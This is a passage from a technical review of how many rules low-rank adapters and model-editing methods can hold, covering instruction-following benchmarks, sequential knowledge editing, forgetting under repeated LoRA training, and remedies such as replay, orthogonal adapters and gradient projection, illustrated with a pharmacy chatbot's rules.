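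To test whether rank limits how many rules an adapter can carry, a researcher could train 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 rules into adapters of rank 1 to 64, with the same number of examples for each rule. One version of the experiment would give every rule its own response, and the other would give all the rules the same refusal. If rank is the main limit, the version with separate responses should start to fail with far fewer rules, and raising the rank should help it more. If both versions fail at about the same number of rules, the adapter is more likely failing to recognize which requests each rule covers.

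The number of examples per rule has to stay constant because otherwise adding rules leaves fewer examples for each one. Liu and colleagues, for example, raised success from 4 to 98 percent with 25 values at depth 1 just by adding examples. A rank sweep with a fixed total of 1,000 examples could easily make a shortage of data look like a limit on rank.

### Applying many rules at once

Even if an update stores every rule perfectly, the model still has to apply every rule relevant to a given answer. Tests that put the rules in the prompt partly isolate this difficulty, because the model doesn't need to have stored them.

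Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave ten models from 2024 and early 2025 up to ten requirements for a piece of writing, or up to six for a computer program. They left out contradictory combinations. The models followed all the requirements less often as the number grew, and the decline was regular enough that a simple statistical model fitted to prompts with up to nine requirements predicted the result for ten with an average error of 3 percentage points.

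Compliance with individual requirements sometimes fell sharply rather than gradually. Kutomanov reports that in the programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept every line under 80 characters 97 percent of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2 percent of the time when there were five others. One of those five required a software license notice, which breaks the length limit if the model writes it in long lines. If that explains the drop, this one conflict reduced compliance with the length limit more than the other added rules combined. Rules that look compatible can conflict in the same way after training.

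IFScale, a later and larger test published by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in 2025, asks a model to write a business report that includes up to 500 specified words. When given 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68 percent of them. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

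Kutomanov's own experiment (October 2026) used an even simpler kind of rule. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in 2024, received a text of random words and a list of replacements, such as "lake" to "stone", and had to make every replacement in the text. Kutomanov estimates that the model could handle 37 to 38 rules with 95 percent of replacements correct, with an uncertainty of about six rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, the estimate fell to 18 or 19 rules.

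Kutomanov measures performance in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a replacement is correct. Under the easiest conditions, GPT-4o mini started 13.8 units above the 95 percent level. Each added rule lowers performance, because it makes the list longer and because the model applies later rules less well. The capacity is the number of rules at which these reductions, added up over the whole list, reach 13.8 units. But the late positions of other rules don't reduce the log-odds of a single replacement. For one of the last rules in a list of about 100, the measured reduction is only about 3.9 units. The figure of 37 or 38 is therefore a strict index for comparing models, and individual replacements don't drop below 95 percent at the 39th rule.

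In a third of the experiment's 2,958 requests, the model skipped lines or stopped early, and every replacement after that point failed. This was more likely with longer texts and more frequent replacements, but the number of rules made no difference among texts with the same length and replacement frequency. The model can therefore break rules in a long answer that it follows easily in a short one.

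*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026) reports results for newer models, namely Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. Each prompt had between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as forbidden words, word counts and an exact opening sentence. With 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed them all, regardless of how Eliav formatted the rules or where they appeared in the prompt.

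A perfect-response rate of zero is compatible with fairly good performance on each rule. If failures were independent, a model that followed each of 80 rules 95 percent of the time would produce a perfect response only 1.7 percent of the time. The result does show that newer models still don't reliably follow every rule at once, at least when all 80 apply to the same answer.

### What prompt limits mean for trained rules

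Trained models can exceed the limits measured by putting rules in a prompt. With a five-task policy at depth 1 in its prompt, Qwen2.5-32B completed 7 percent of requests. After training on the same policy, it completed 98 percent without the document in its prompt. Qwen3-32B fell from 82 percent with the document to 78 percent after the same training. Training can evidently teach a model to carry out rules that it can't work out from a written description, and it helps most when a model handles the written version badly.

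Some prompted rules also fail because the model loses track of them. Kutomanov describes a dialogue benchmark, MMMT-IF, in which users add requirements over as many as 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points. A trained rule doesn't get lost in a long conversation in quite this way, although the model still has to recognize when it applies.

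Compliance also depends on the type of rule. In a 2026 experiment by Mittal that Kutomanov also reviews, models had to meet requirements about the form of an answer while solving increasingly hard problems. Compliance fell most for requirements about the end of the answer, by up to half, and hardly fell for prohibitions. Many safety rules are prohibitions, so they may hold up better under load than the averages from prompt tests suggest. The pharmacy's medical rule has a prohibition, "do not recommend a dose", and a positive duty, "refer the customer to a pharmacist". If the same pattern holds for trained rules, a model giving a long or complicated answer is more likely to omit the referral than to recommend a dose.

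The main difference is how many rules apply at once. In the tests by Eliav and Jaroslawicz and colleagues, every rule constrains every response. The pharmacy's rules have narrow scopes, so a message that asks about a dose, a relative's address and a late refund triggers only three. With eighty such rules, the update would have to store all eighty and the model would have to pick out the ones that apply, but it would rarely have to follow more than a few in the same answer.

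## Interference between successive model edits

In the experiments on safety policies and business rules, the model learned all its rules together, but a developer who finds a problem after release has to add a correction to a model that already holds earlier ones. Most of the evidence on how these corrections affect one another comes from model editing, where researchers insert hundreds or thousands of facts in sequence and check how many the model retains. Rules of conduct often lack the named subject and single right answer that these facts usually have, and without a named subject they may be much harder to add this way.

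### How locate-then-edit methods write a fact

The most common editing methods first locate the layers from which a model retrieves a fact, then edit a matrix there. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, explain that recalling where the Eiffel Tower stands depends heavily on a few MLP layers. In each layer, the first projection turns the model's internal state at the subject's name into a key, k, and the down-projection, W, turns k into an output that carries the fact. The method searches for a new output, v, that would make the model give the new answer, then changes W so that k produces v.

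ROME, an editing method from 2022, does this for one fact in one layer:

Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

This rank-one change adds exactly the missing v − Wk to the output for k. (The full method also corrects for directions that many keys share, using the same matrix C⁻¹ that appeared in the measurements of overlap between facts.)

MEMIT, its successor, writes a batch of facts at once. Let K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and the outputs they should produce, and K₀ and V₀ a large sample of existing keys and outputs. MEMIT chooses the change Δ that minimizes

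‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term measures the error on the new facts and the second the disturbance to existing knowledge, with λ setting the balance. This is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

Δ = R₁K₁ᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R₁ = V₁ − WK₁

MEMIT also spreads the update over several neighboring layers, such as layers 4 to 8 of Llama3-8B, so that no single matrix has to change as much.

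AlphaEdit, from 2025, replaces the second term with a strict condition. It multiplies each update by a matrix P that removes every input direction the existing keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. The remaining directions are called the null space of the existing knowledge, and an update confined to them would leave the outputs for all existing keys unchanged.

### Why edit counts are not counts per rank

Each new fact adds a rank-one update to the matrix, but the sum of many edits can have a much higher rank because the updates don't have to share directions. After 2,000 edits, the total change to one matrix can have a rank of up to 2,000. At that rank, an adapter storing the change would be 125 times the size of a rank-16 adapter for the same matrix. An editing method that still works after 2,000 edits therefore provides no evidence that a rank-16 adapter could hold 2,000 facts.

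*Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* keeps every edit within a fixed rank by freezing an adapter's A matrix, whose rows are orthogonal, and changing only B. On the seven-billion-parameter vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5, the method scored 94.6 percent on 100 edits to image captions with a rank of 512. On the smaller BLIP2-OPT, it scored 83.1 percent with a rank of 128. Scores rose with rank but leveled off at around 512.

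These results don't show how many edits fit at a given rank, because even the lowest rank tested was higher than the number of edits. The scoring formula also measures each edit right after it is made, so an early edit that later ones erased would still count as a success.

Training the A matrix along with B, as ordinary LoRA does, instead of freezing it lowered the score on LLaVA-v1.5 from 94.6 to 83.7 percent. The score for leaving unrelated image questions unchanged fell from 89.7 to 44.4. When A changes, the r numbers it computes from an old key change too, so the columns of B that earlier edits wrote no longer receive the inputs they were written for.

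### Why the null space leaks

A model's existing keys usually use every input direction to some extent, so AlphaEdit makes its edits in rarely used directions, those whose singular values in K₀K₀ᵀ are below a threshold such as 0.02. Each edit still causes a small disturbance, and these disturbances add up over successive edits.

In their work on BetaEdit, Liu and colleagues measured knowledge leakage, the disturbance of existing knowledge by edits, over 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B. AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and often exceeded that of methods with no null-space constraint, such as MEMIT. A likely reason is that AlphaEdit drops the penalty for disturbing existing knowledge, because its null-space constraint should in theory prevent any disturbance. Without the penalty, nothing discourages a large change in a direction that existing knowledge uses only a little.

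BetaEdit makes two changes. It restores the penalty, and it protects the keys of earlier edits as well as the keys of the model's original knowledge. The second change builds on a technique called history-aware editing. In the version based on MEMIT, the update for edit t is

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + Σ kₛkₛᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, summed over all earlier edits s

where rₜ is the missing part of the output. The sum makes it costly to change the response to any earlier key, so the new update avoids those directions. The editor has to store only the running total, which stays the same size however many edits it covers.

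Protecting old edits preserves the model's general abilities as well as the edits themselves. Liu and colleagues explain this by proving that history-aware updates add up to a smaller total change in the weights, provided the edits don't conflict. The result must also depend on strong protection of the original knowledge. When that protection is very weak and two keys have a cosine of 0.9, protecting the first key makes the total change larger, because the second update has to amplify the small difference between them. The experiments used strong protection (a large λ), and the total change was smaller.

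Other ways of shrinking the updates worked less well. Doubling λ, or protecting the keys of randomly chosen subjects instead of those from the earlier edits, reduced the total change somewhat but made the edits less successful.

BetaEdit also removes the earlier edits' keys from the null space, recomputing P every 1,000 edits. The table shows the percentage of CounterFact edits for which Llama3-8B gave the new answer as its top prediction. The researchers made the edits one at a time, and all the methods except LoRA protected earlier keys in some way.

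| Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 48.0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |

Removing either of BetaEdit's two changes reduced success on this model to zero at 5,000 edits. Three other methods, including MEMIT, also still worked after 10,000 edits once Liu and colleagues added the null-space protection for earlier edits.

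Survival has a fairly weak meaning here. After 10,000 edits, BetaEdit's success on reworded questions was 57.4 percent. Accuracy on questions about neighboring facts fell from 21.8 percent before editing to 10.2 percent, and on Qwen3-4B it fell from 14.0 to 3.8 percent. General ability held up better, with Llama3-8B scoring 60.1 on MMLU after 300 edits and 57.4 after 10,000.

### When edits have no subject to attach to

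All those results come from edits attached to the subject's name. In CounterFact, each edit has a different subject, so the keys differ too. Liu and colleagues also attached each edit to the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". The table gives success rates on Llama3-8B.

| Where the edit attaches | Earlier keys protected? | 300 edits | 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
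| Subject | Yes | 96.8 | 95.6 |
| Subject | No | 79.7 | 0 |
| Last token | Yes | 54.7 | 0 |
| Last token | No | 26.3 | 0 |

With edits at the last token, protecting earlier keys doubled the success rate at 300 edits but did not prevent collapse by 2,000. By then the model's MMLU score was 10, the same as always choosing one letter would earn on this version of the score. The other two models showed the same pattern, with success rates of 50.8 and 65.4 percent after 300 edits with this protection.

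Successive edits interfere when their keys are similar. If 300 prompts end in "is", the edits have to produce 300 different outputs from nearly identical keys. Protecting the earlier keys can't solve this, because the update can then use only the part of the new key that the earlier keys don't share, and that part is very small. Liu and colleagues expect similar trouble when several edits share a subject, or when prompts are long and mention several subjects.

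Rules of conduct may resemble this harder case, though nobody seems to have run the comparison on rules. The pharmacy's medical rule has to apply to "Can my son have half of one of these?", which contains no name that an editor could attach the rule to. The same customer might also ask about a dose, an address and a refund in one message. An editor could instead attach the rule to the end of the request, where the model is about to answer, but in a chat model every request ends with the same marker that opens the assistant's turn. The keys there could therefore be very similar, at least in early layers, where that position does not yet hold much information about the request.

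Rules may also do better than the last-token edits, for several reasons. LoRA training doesn't tie a rule to one token or to early layers, so it can use whatever position and layer best separate the requests. Several rules may share a response, such as a refusal, and similar keys do no harm when they require the same output. A developer might also have 20 rules, compared with the experiment's 300 edits, although each rule would have to cover many wordings.

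The subject-based counts are probably too optimistic for rules with different responses. Even the best result at 300 edits would be poor for a set of safety rules. If each of 20 rules held 96.8 percent of the time and failures were independent, all 20 would hold only 52 percent of the time.

### Why published edit counts disagree

Estimates of how many edits a model can take range from fewer than 25 to more than 10,000, and the same method can perform very well in one paper and fail in another.

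In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) found that on both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, ROME had lost all its earlier edits by the 25th edit, along with the model's answers to unrelated questions. MEMIT kept both on GPT-J at every checkpoint, but Singh doesn't give the number of edits at the last one. Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reports much slower decline for ROME on Llama-2 7B. In *LadderEdit*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit as baselines for their own method and got much worse results for MEMIT than Liu and colleagues did.

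| Method | Source | Model | Number of edits | Edits that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Singh | GPT-2 XL | 25 | 0% |
| ROME | Guo | Llama-2 7B | 25 | 85% |
| ROME | Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 100 | 8% |
| MEMIT | Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 100 | 3% |
| MEMIT | Liu and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 5,000 | 97% |
| AlphaEdit | Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 62% |
| AlphaEdit | Suresh and Hariharan | Llama3-8B | 2,000 | 94% |

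The rows for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model all use ZsRE, a set of factual questions, so the benchmark can't explain those differences. Part of the gap for MEMIT probably arises because Liu and colleagues added protection for earlier keys. Batch size is a likely factor for AlphaEdit. Suresh and Hariharan wrote the facts in batches of 100, so 2,000 edits took 20 updates, and the method could solve for all the facts in a batch together, which it can't do for a developer who ships one correction at a time.

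Definitions of success also vary. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's original results, which went up to 3,000 edits, and then continued to 10,000. On CounterFact, success was between 48 and 49 percent at 5,000 edits on all four models they tested. They counted an edit as successful if the model rated the new answer above the old one, so a model that had lost everything would score about 50 percent. Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the top prediction, and they report zero success for AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B at 5,000 edits, so both results indicate that the edits were gone.

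The result for GPT-J is harder to believe because the success rate fell from 99.8 percent at 2,000 edits to 48.3 percent at 5,000, then rose to 97.8 percent at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9 percent for AlphaEdit on GPT-J at 5,000 edits, by the stricter standard, which suggests that something went wrong in the test that gave 48.3 percent. The limit of about 5,000 edits is therefore better supported for Llama3-8B than as a general rule.

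Model design can matter more than any of this. After 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit reached 99.8 percent on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45 percent on Gemma2-2B and 49 percent on Phi3-3.8B. Both of the lower scores are no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma's extra normalization step after each MLP layer rescales the edit, which violates AlphaEdit's assumption that an edit adds to the model's internal state. Phi3 stores some of its matrices in fused form, which may interfere with the step that locates the fact.

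Success rates can fall even without interference. Yu and colleagues also gave each edit its own adapter and activated only the right one for each test, so the edits couldn't affect one another. On Qwen2.5-7B, success still fell from 100 percent for a stream of 100 edits to 77 percent for a stream of 2,000, presumably because the longer stream contained harder edits. Isolating interference requires testing the same edits both alone and as part of the full series.

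### Damage that edit tests miss

An editing method can preserve every edit and still ruin the model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in sequence with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model ended up at chance on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent:

| Method | Model | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
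|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 24.3% |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | Mistral-7B | 21.3% |

Throughout these runs, edit success stayed at 100 percent, and the standard test on neighboring facts showed nothing unusual. MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B did far better, with MMLU falling only from 62.8 to 60.5 percent. Anand used the editors' published settings except for a smaller sample of existing keys, which could have weakened the protection of existing knowledge in MEMIT and AlphaEdit but can't explain the LoRA result.

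Even MMLU can fail to detect damage from editing. Qwen2.5-7B's score was unchanged, at exactly 62.75 percent, after 1,000 edits with a LoRA adapter on gentler settings. Anand then tested how the model weighed documents against its own memory, using facts that no edit had touched. Each question came with a passage that supported or contradicted the model's remembered answer, and Anand measured how strongly the model preferred one answer to the other. After editing, these preferences varied 36 percent less from fact to fact, and a strong preference was a much less reliable sign that the model had chosen correctly.

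This lowered accuracy from 59.2 to 47.1 percent in a test where the model had to answer from retrieved documents, some of them outdated or deliberately misleading. Random changes of the same size to the same layers had almost no effect on how well the model weighed evidence. But the adapter also tripled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

Factual edits can also weaken safety behavior. Suresh and Hariharan tested the edited models on XSTest, which mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama3-8B started with the best score and kept it until about 5,000 edits, after which its score fell sharply. The other three models scored lower from early on and changed little after that. None of the edits concerned safety. A pharmacy that corrected thousands of product facts this way could therefore damage its medical rule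 without editing it.

### A thesis that counts edits at each rank

Guo's thesis comes closest to measuring the number of edits against rank. It reports how many edits Llama-2 7B could take before it retained fewer than 90 percent of a set of 5,000 unrelated trivia facts:

| Rank | Edits | Edits per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 34 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 51 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 89 | 8.9 |

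The trend is nearly linear, but the experiment doesn't establish a capacity of roughly ten constraints per unit of rank, mainly because the ranks don't describe the accumulated update. Guo calls the method "rank-r ROME" without defining it. Ordinary ROME makes a rank-one change for each fact. If each edit made a rank-10 change, it's unclear why the extra rank would help, since one key needs only one direction. If each update wrote ten facts together, then 89 facts took about nine updates, and the result would mean that damage depends more on the number of updates than on the number of facts. Either way, the total change after 89 edits could have a rank of 89 or more, which is too high for a rank-10 adapter.

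The count also measures damage to other knowledge, which occurred while most of the edits still worked. After 50 edits in Guo's table for ordinary ROME, 76 percent of edits still succeeded, but the model retained only 58 percent of the trivia facts. The count is a reasonable limit for a developer who cares about side effects, but it isn't the number of edits the update can hold.

Guo derives a formula for the rank-one limit from superposition:

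K* = τ√d / (cη(1 − 1/α))

Here d is the model's width, c describes how much its features overlap, η is the average size of an edit, α is the number of features per dimension, and τ is the amount of disturbance the model can tolerate. For Llama-2 7B, the formula gives 12.8, close to the measured 13. But Guo chose τ to match the point at which retention of trivia facts starts to suffer, which is also how the experiment defines the limit. Values of τ from 0.05 to 0.15 fall within the range Guo considers and give predictions from 6 to 19.

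Guo's limit of 13 edits also doesn't follow from the derivation's assumptions. Guo assumes that disturbances from different edits are independent, so the variance of their total grows in proportion to the number of edits, and the typical total disturbance grows only with the square root of that number. With the same constants, this gives a limit of about 85 edits. A limit of 13 requires the disturbances to add up in the same direction, which may well happen in practice, since successive edits often point in similar directions.

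At rank r, the formula predicts a limit of r times as many edits as at rank 1, plus a correction of order r²/d. At rank 10 the correction is about 0.02, so the predicted limit is about 130 edits. Guo takes the measured limit of 89 as confirmation of the correction, but the correction is too small to explain a shortfall of 41 edits and, if anything, would raise the limit.

Some of the reported numbers also conflict. In the thesis's text, ROME falls below 90 percent retention at about 15 edits in one place and 13 in another, but the table shows 90.8 percent at 10 edits and 84.1 percent at 15, which implies that retention drops below 90 percent near 11 edits. MEMIT stays above 90 percent until about 25 edits in the text, but the table shows it at 83.7 percent by then.

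At most, the experiment supports the conclusion that increasing whatever Guo varied as rank allowed more edits before other knowledge degraded, with diminishing returns. It doesn't justify estimating how many safety rules an adapter can carry by multiplying its rank by ten.

### How much rank a single edit needs

Yu and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each edit, which gives a cleaner measurement of a narrower quantity, the rank a single edit needs. Their method, LadderEdit, first trains a full adapter, apparently of rank 8. It then cuts the adapter down to its strongest rank-one piece and tests whether the edit still works, covers rewordings and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. If the piece fails, LadderEdit restores one rank at a time until the edit passes.

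Across 2,000 edits, rank one was enough for 81.2 percent on ZsRE and 76.4 percent on CounterFact. Only 3.1 and 4.7 percent, respectively, needed the full rank. In another 4.3 and 6.7 percent, the rank-one version passed the tests but the full adapter failed them, so the extra directions made these edits fail. Extra directions seemed to do similar harm in refusal training.

A developer can reasonably expect that many corrections would each fit in their own rank-one update. But the experiment used a separate adapter for each of its 2,000 edits and supplied the right one for each question, so it didn't test competition for space inside a shared adapter or the problem of choosing the right adapter for a request.

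## Forgetting when one adapter is trained repeatedly

LadderEdit avoids conflicts between corrections by giving each one its own adapter. A developer might prefer to keep a single adapter and train it again for each new rule. This can erase earlier rules even when the adapter has room for all of them, so losing a rule doesn't prove that the adapter was full.

### How new training overwrites an old rule

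Training adjusts the adapter's numbers in many small steps. Each step starts from the gradient, g_new, which lists how steeply the error on the new examples rises as each number increases. The training software then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, ηg_new. If g_old is the gradient of the error on the old rule's examples, the same step changes the old error by approximately

−η(g_old · g_new)

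When the dot product is positive, the new training also makes the model follow the old rule more reliably. When it is negative, the model follows the old rule less reliably, and the new training data contain no examples of the old rule to correct this.

Once a rule is well trained, the gradient of its error is close to zero, so the formula predicts that training on a new rule will do little harm at first. But as the adapter's weights move further, the error on the old rule grows roughly with the square of the distance. It grows quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others, and training on the new rule includes nothing to avoid the directions where it grows quickly.

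Suppose the pharmacy first trains its medical rule into a rank-one adapter. In each adapted matrix, the single row of A responds to dose questions and the single column of B pushes the model toward a referral. The pharmacy then adds the privacy rule, which needs an identity check instead. Because there is only one row and one column, training changes both to fit the new rule. A rank-16 adapter has room for both rules, but they can still interfere. If the row that detects dose questions also responds a little to requests for an address, training will change the matching column of B because doing so quickly reduces the error on the new rule.

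Because a low-rank adapter has few output directions, it leaves many of the model's original abilities intact. But its rules have to share those directions, so training it on a new rule is more likely to disturb an old one.

### Whether LoRA forgets less

The belief that LoRA protects existing abilities comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama-2-7B on programming or mathematics and tracked its average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on programming questions and answers, the model averaged 41.4 percent with full fine-tuning and 50.9 percent with a rank-64 adapter.

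The adapter also learned less than full fine-tuning. On the programming test HumanEval, the model scored 35.8 percent at rank 16 and 41.7 percent at rank 64, compared with 49.7 percent for full fine-tuning. A rank-256 adapter closed this gap, but on mathematics an adapter of that size forgot almost as much as full fine-tuning did. Raising the rank therefore increased both learning and forgetting. All these measurements follow a single round of training and concern abilities the model already had, so they don't show how well an adapter retains what it learned in earlier rounds.

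Later work found exceptions to both claims in the title. Thinking Machines Lab's rank-1 results show that LoRA doesn't always learn less than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less even when both methods learned the new task equally well, but some choices of learning rate and scaling constant reversed the result. They traced the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the adapted matrix that don't resemble any of the original matrix's directions. Weakening these directions restored much of the lost ability and barely affected the new task. When they trained models on many tasks in sequence, the LoRA models accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to forget earlier tasks more than fully fine-tuned models did.

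LoRA forgot more in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), in which Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave two chat models supervised safety training followed by DPO. The table shows the models' scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

| Model | Before | Full, after supervised stage | LoRA, after supervised stage | Full, after both | LoRA, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 57.3 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 29.4 |
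| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 43.3 | 16.8 |

LoRA was about six points behind full fine-tuning after one stage and more than 20 points behind after two. This contrasts with the rank-one refusal training, which left reasoning nearly intact. Training settings may explain part of the difference, since LoRA is sensitive to them. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita, 2026) reports five LoRA runs on a financial classification task that beat the original model on every test, including general ability. Four of the five used the same low learning rate. The researchers selected these runs for their good results, so a typical run may forget more.

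Adapters also don't use all the rank they have. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, measured the effective rank of an update, which equals r if all r rank-one pieces are equally strong and approaches 1 if one piece dominates. With singular values σᵢ and shares pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, it is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

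On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank-512 adapter had an effective rank of only 265. Adding a reward for spreading the update more evenly reduced forgetting at rank 512, lowering perplexity on encyclopedia text from 15.5 to 14.5 while training fit stayed about the same. The reward made almost no difference at rank 4, so it would do little for a small safety adapter. Because the training data were a shuffled mixture of mathematics, translation and Hausa instructions, this experiment also tested whether the model kept its original abilities, not whether it kept what it had learned in earlier rounds of training.

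The same experiments cast some doubt on intruder dimensions as a full explanation. With or without the reward, about 96 or 97 percent of the adapted matrices' total singular value lay in directions unlike the original ones, yet the models trained with the reward forgot much less. (Sawada and Goyal counted every direction, while Shuttleworth and colleagues concentrated on the ten strongest.)

### Replay

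Replay mixes examples of earlier rules into the training data for a new one, so that breaking an old rule raises the training loss. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model stays safe after training on one ordinary task. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful. They then trained it on school mathematics, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, or on programming. Both stages used rank-8 LoRA. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards.

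| Second stage | After mathematics | After sentiment | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Replay (DER) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Matching the old model's internal states (LwF) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Penalty on changing important weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

Dark experience replay (DER) stores each safety example with the scores the safety-trained model gave to possible next tokens, and penalizes departures from those scores. It needed only 250 stored examples alongside 5,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on mathematics was 22.0 percent with DER, compared with 24.8 percent after ordinary training.

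A rank-8 update evidently had enough capacity to learn mathematics without erasing the safety training, so limited capacity doesn't explain why ordinary training erased it. A developer who sees an old rule fail after an update should therefore try replay before raising the rank.

The weight penalty did much worse. A related method helps somewhat with the model's original abilities, and in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) it recovered roughly four percentage points of what ordinary LoRA lost.

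Replay can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Alssum and colleagues also tested second-stage data that was 10 percent harmful, as a malicious customer of a fine-tuning service might supply. DER kept attack success between 1.7 and 5.9 percent, but the models refused 9 to 16 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with about 1 percent after ordinary training, probably because the stored examples were all refusals. LwF, which stores no examples, refused at most 3 percent of these requests, but attack success after training on mathematics rose from 2.7 to 55.6 percent when the harmful share of the data doubled.

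For the pharmacy, this suggests replaying "Do you stock the 200 mg tablets?" along with the dose questions. The amount of replay also matters. When Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 general examples into 10,000 safety examples to protect general ability, Qwen2.5-7B's two-stage safety score on StrongREJECT was 73.2 percent, compared with 95.5 percent without them.

### Separate parts for separate lessons

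Another remedy is to keep each task in a separate part of the update. O-LoRA (2023), which started much of this work, gives each new task its own LoRA matrices, trains them to be orthogonal to those of earlier tasks, and keeps the earlier matrices frozen. The total rank grows with every task, so ten tasks at rank 16 each produce a rank-160 update.

Orthogonal matrices don't guarantee that an old rule is safe. The key for a dose question may have components along both the old and new rows of A, and so activate both. Null-space editing tries to avoid this by protecting the keys themselves.

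*LoRI* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) keeps tasks separate within an adapter of fixed rank. It freezes A at random values and lets each task change only the tenth of B's entries that grew largest in a trial run on that task. To test whether safety survives one later task, the researchers trained a rank-32 adapter for Llama-3-8B on data that included 2,000 safety instructions, then trained it further on language understanding, mathematics or programming.

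Before the second stage, ordinary LoRA refused 91.6 percent of harmful requests and LoRI refused 93.8 percent. Ordinary LoRA then lost much of its safety training, especially when the second task was language understanding, which had about 170,000 training examples. LoRI retained the most safety training, but it generally learned the new tasks less well than a version that could change all of B, which also reduced forgetting somewhat. Freezing A probably helps because old keys still produce the same r numbers, as in the edits to vision-language models.

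The entries chosen for different tasks overlapped by only about 1 percent. If that is a share of all entries, it is the overlap expected by chance when each task uses a random tenth of them, and a second task would still overwrite a tenth of the first task's entries. At a tenth per task, at most ten tasks could fit without any overlap.

### Gradient projection

Gradient projection removes the part of each training step that would disturb an earlier lesson. If the columns of U are orthonormal vectors that span the protected directions, the method replaces the gradient g with

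g′ = g − UUᵀg

For example, an adapter might have just two numbers, x and y. The old rule works as long as x is 1, and training on it ended at (1, 0). The new rule works best at (4, 4), and its error is half the squared distance from that point. Ordinary training moves in the direction (3, 4) until it reaches (4, 4), which breaks the old rule. With U = (1, 0), projection changes the direction to (0, 4), so training ends at (1, 4) and the old rule still works. The new rule's error falls from 12.5 to 4.5, or 36 percent of its starting value, and more training with this projection won't lower it further. Replay that gives both rules equal weight would end in between, at (2.5, 4).

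Projection interferes less with learning a new rule when that rule has several solutions. If the new rule holds whenever 3x + 4y = 28, ordinary training still ends at (4, 4), but projected training ends at (1, 6.25), where both rules hold. A real adapter has thousands or millions of numbers, so such alternatives will often exist.

The protection is only approximate in a real network because the important directions shift as training proceeds. Sun and colleagues used projection to test whether general ability survives safety training, with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. They protected two directions, the gradients on small sets of examples of helpfulness and truthfulness, and recomputed them every few steps. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after both stages of safety training:

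| Test | Before | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Safety (StrongREJECT) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |

Projection preserved instruction following and factual accuracy, but MMLU scores fell slightly, so protecting two directions doesn't protect every capability. Projection can also reduce what the model learns from safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the safety score on requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, rose from 15.8 to 59.4 without projection but only to 45.8 with it.

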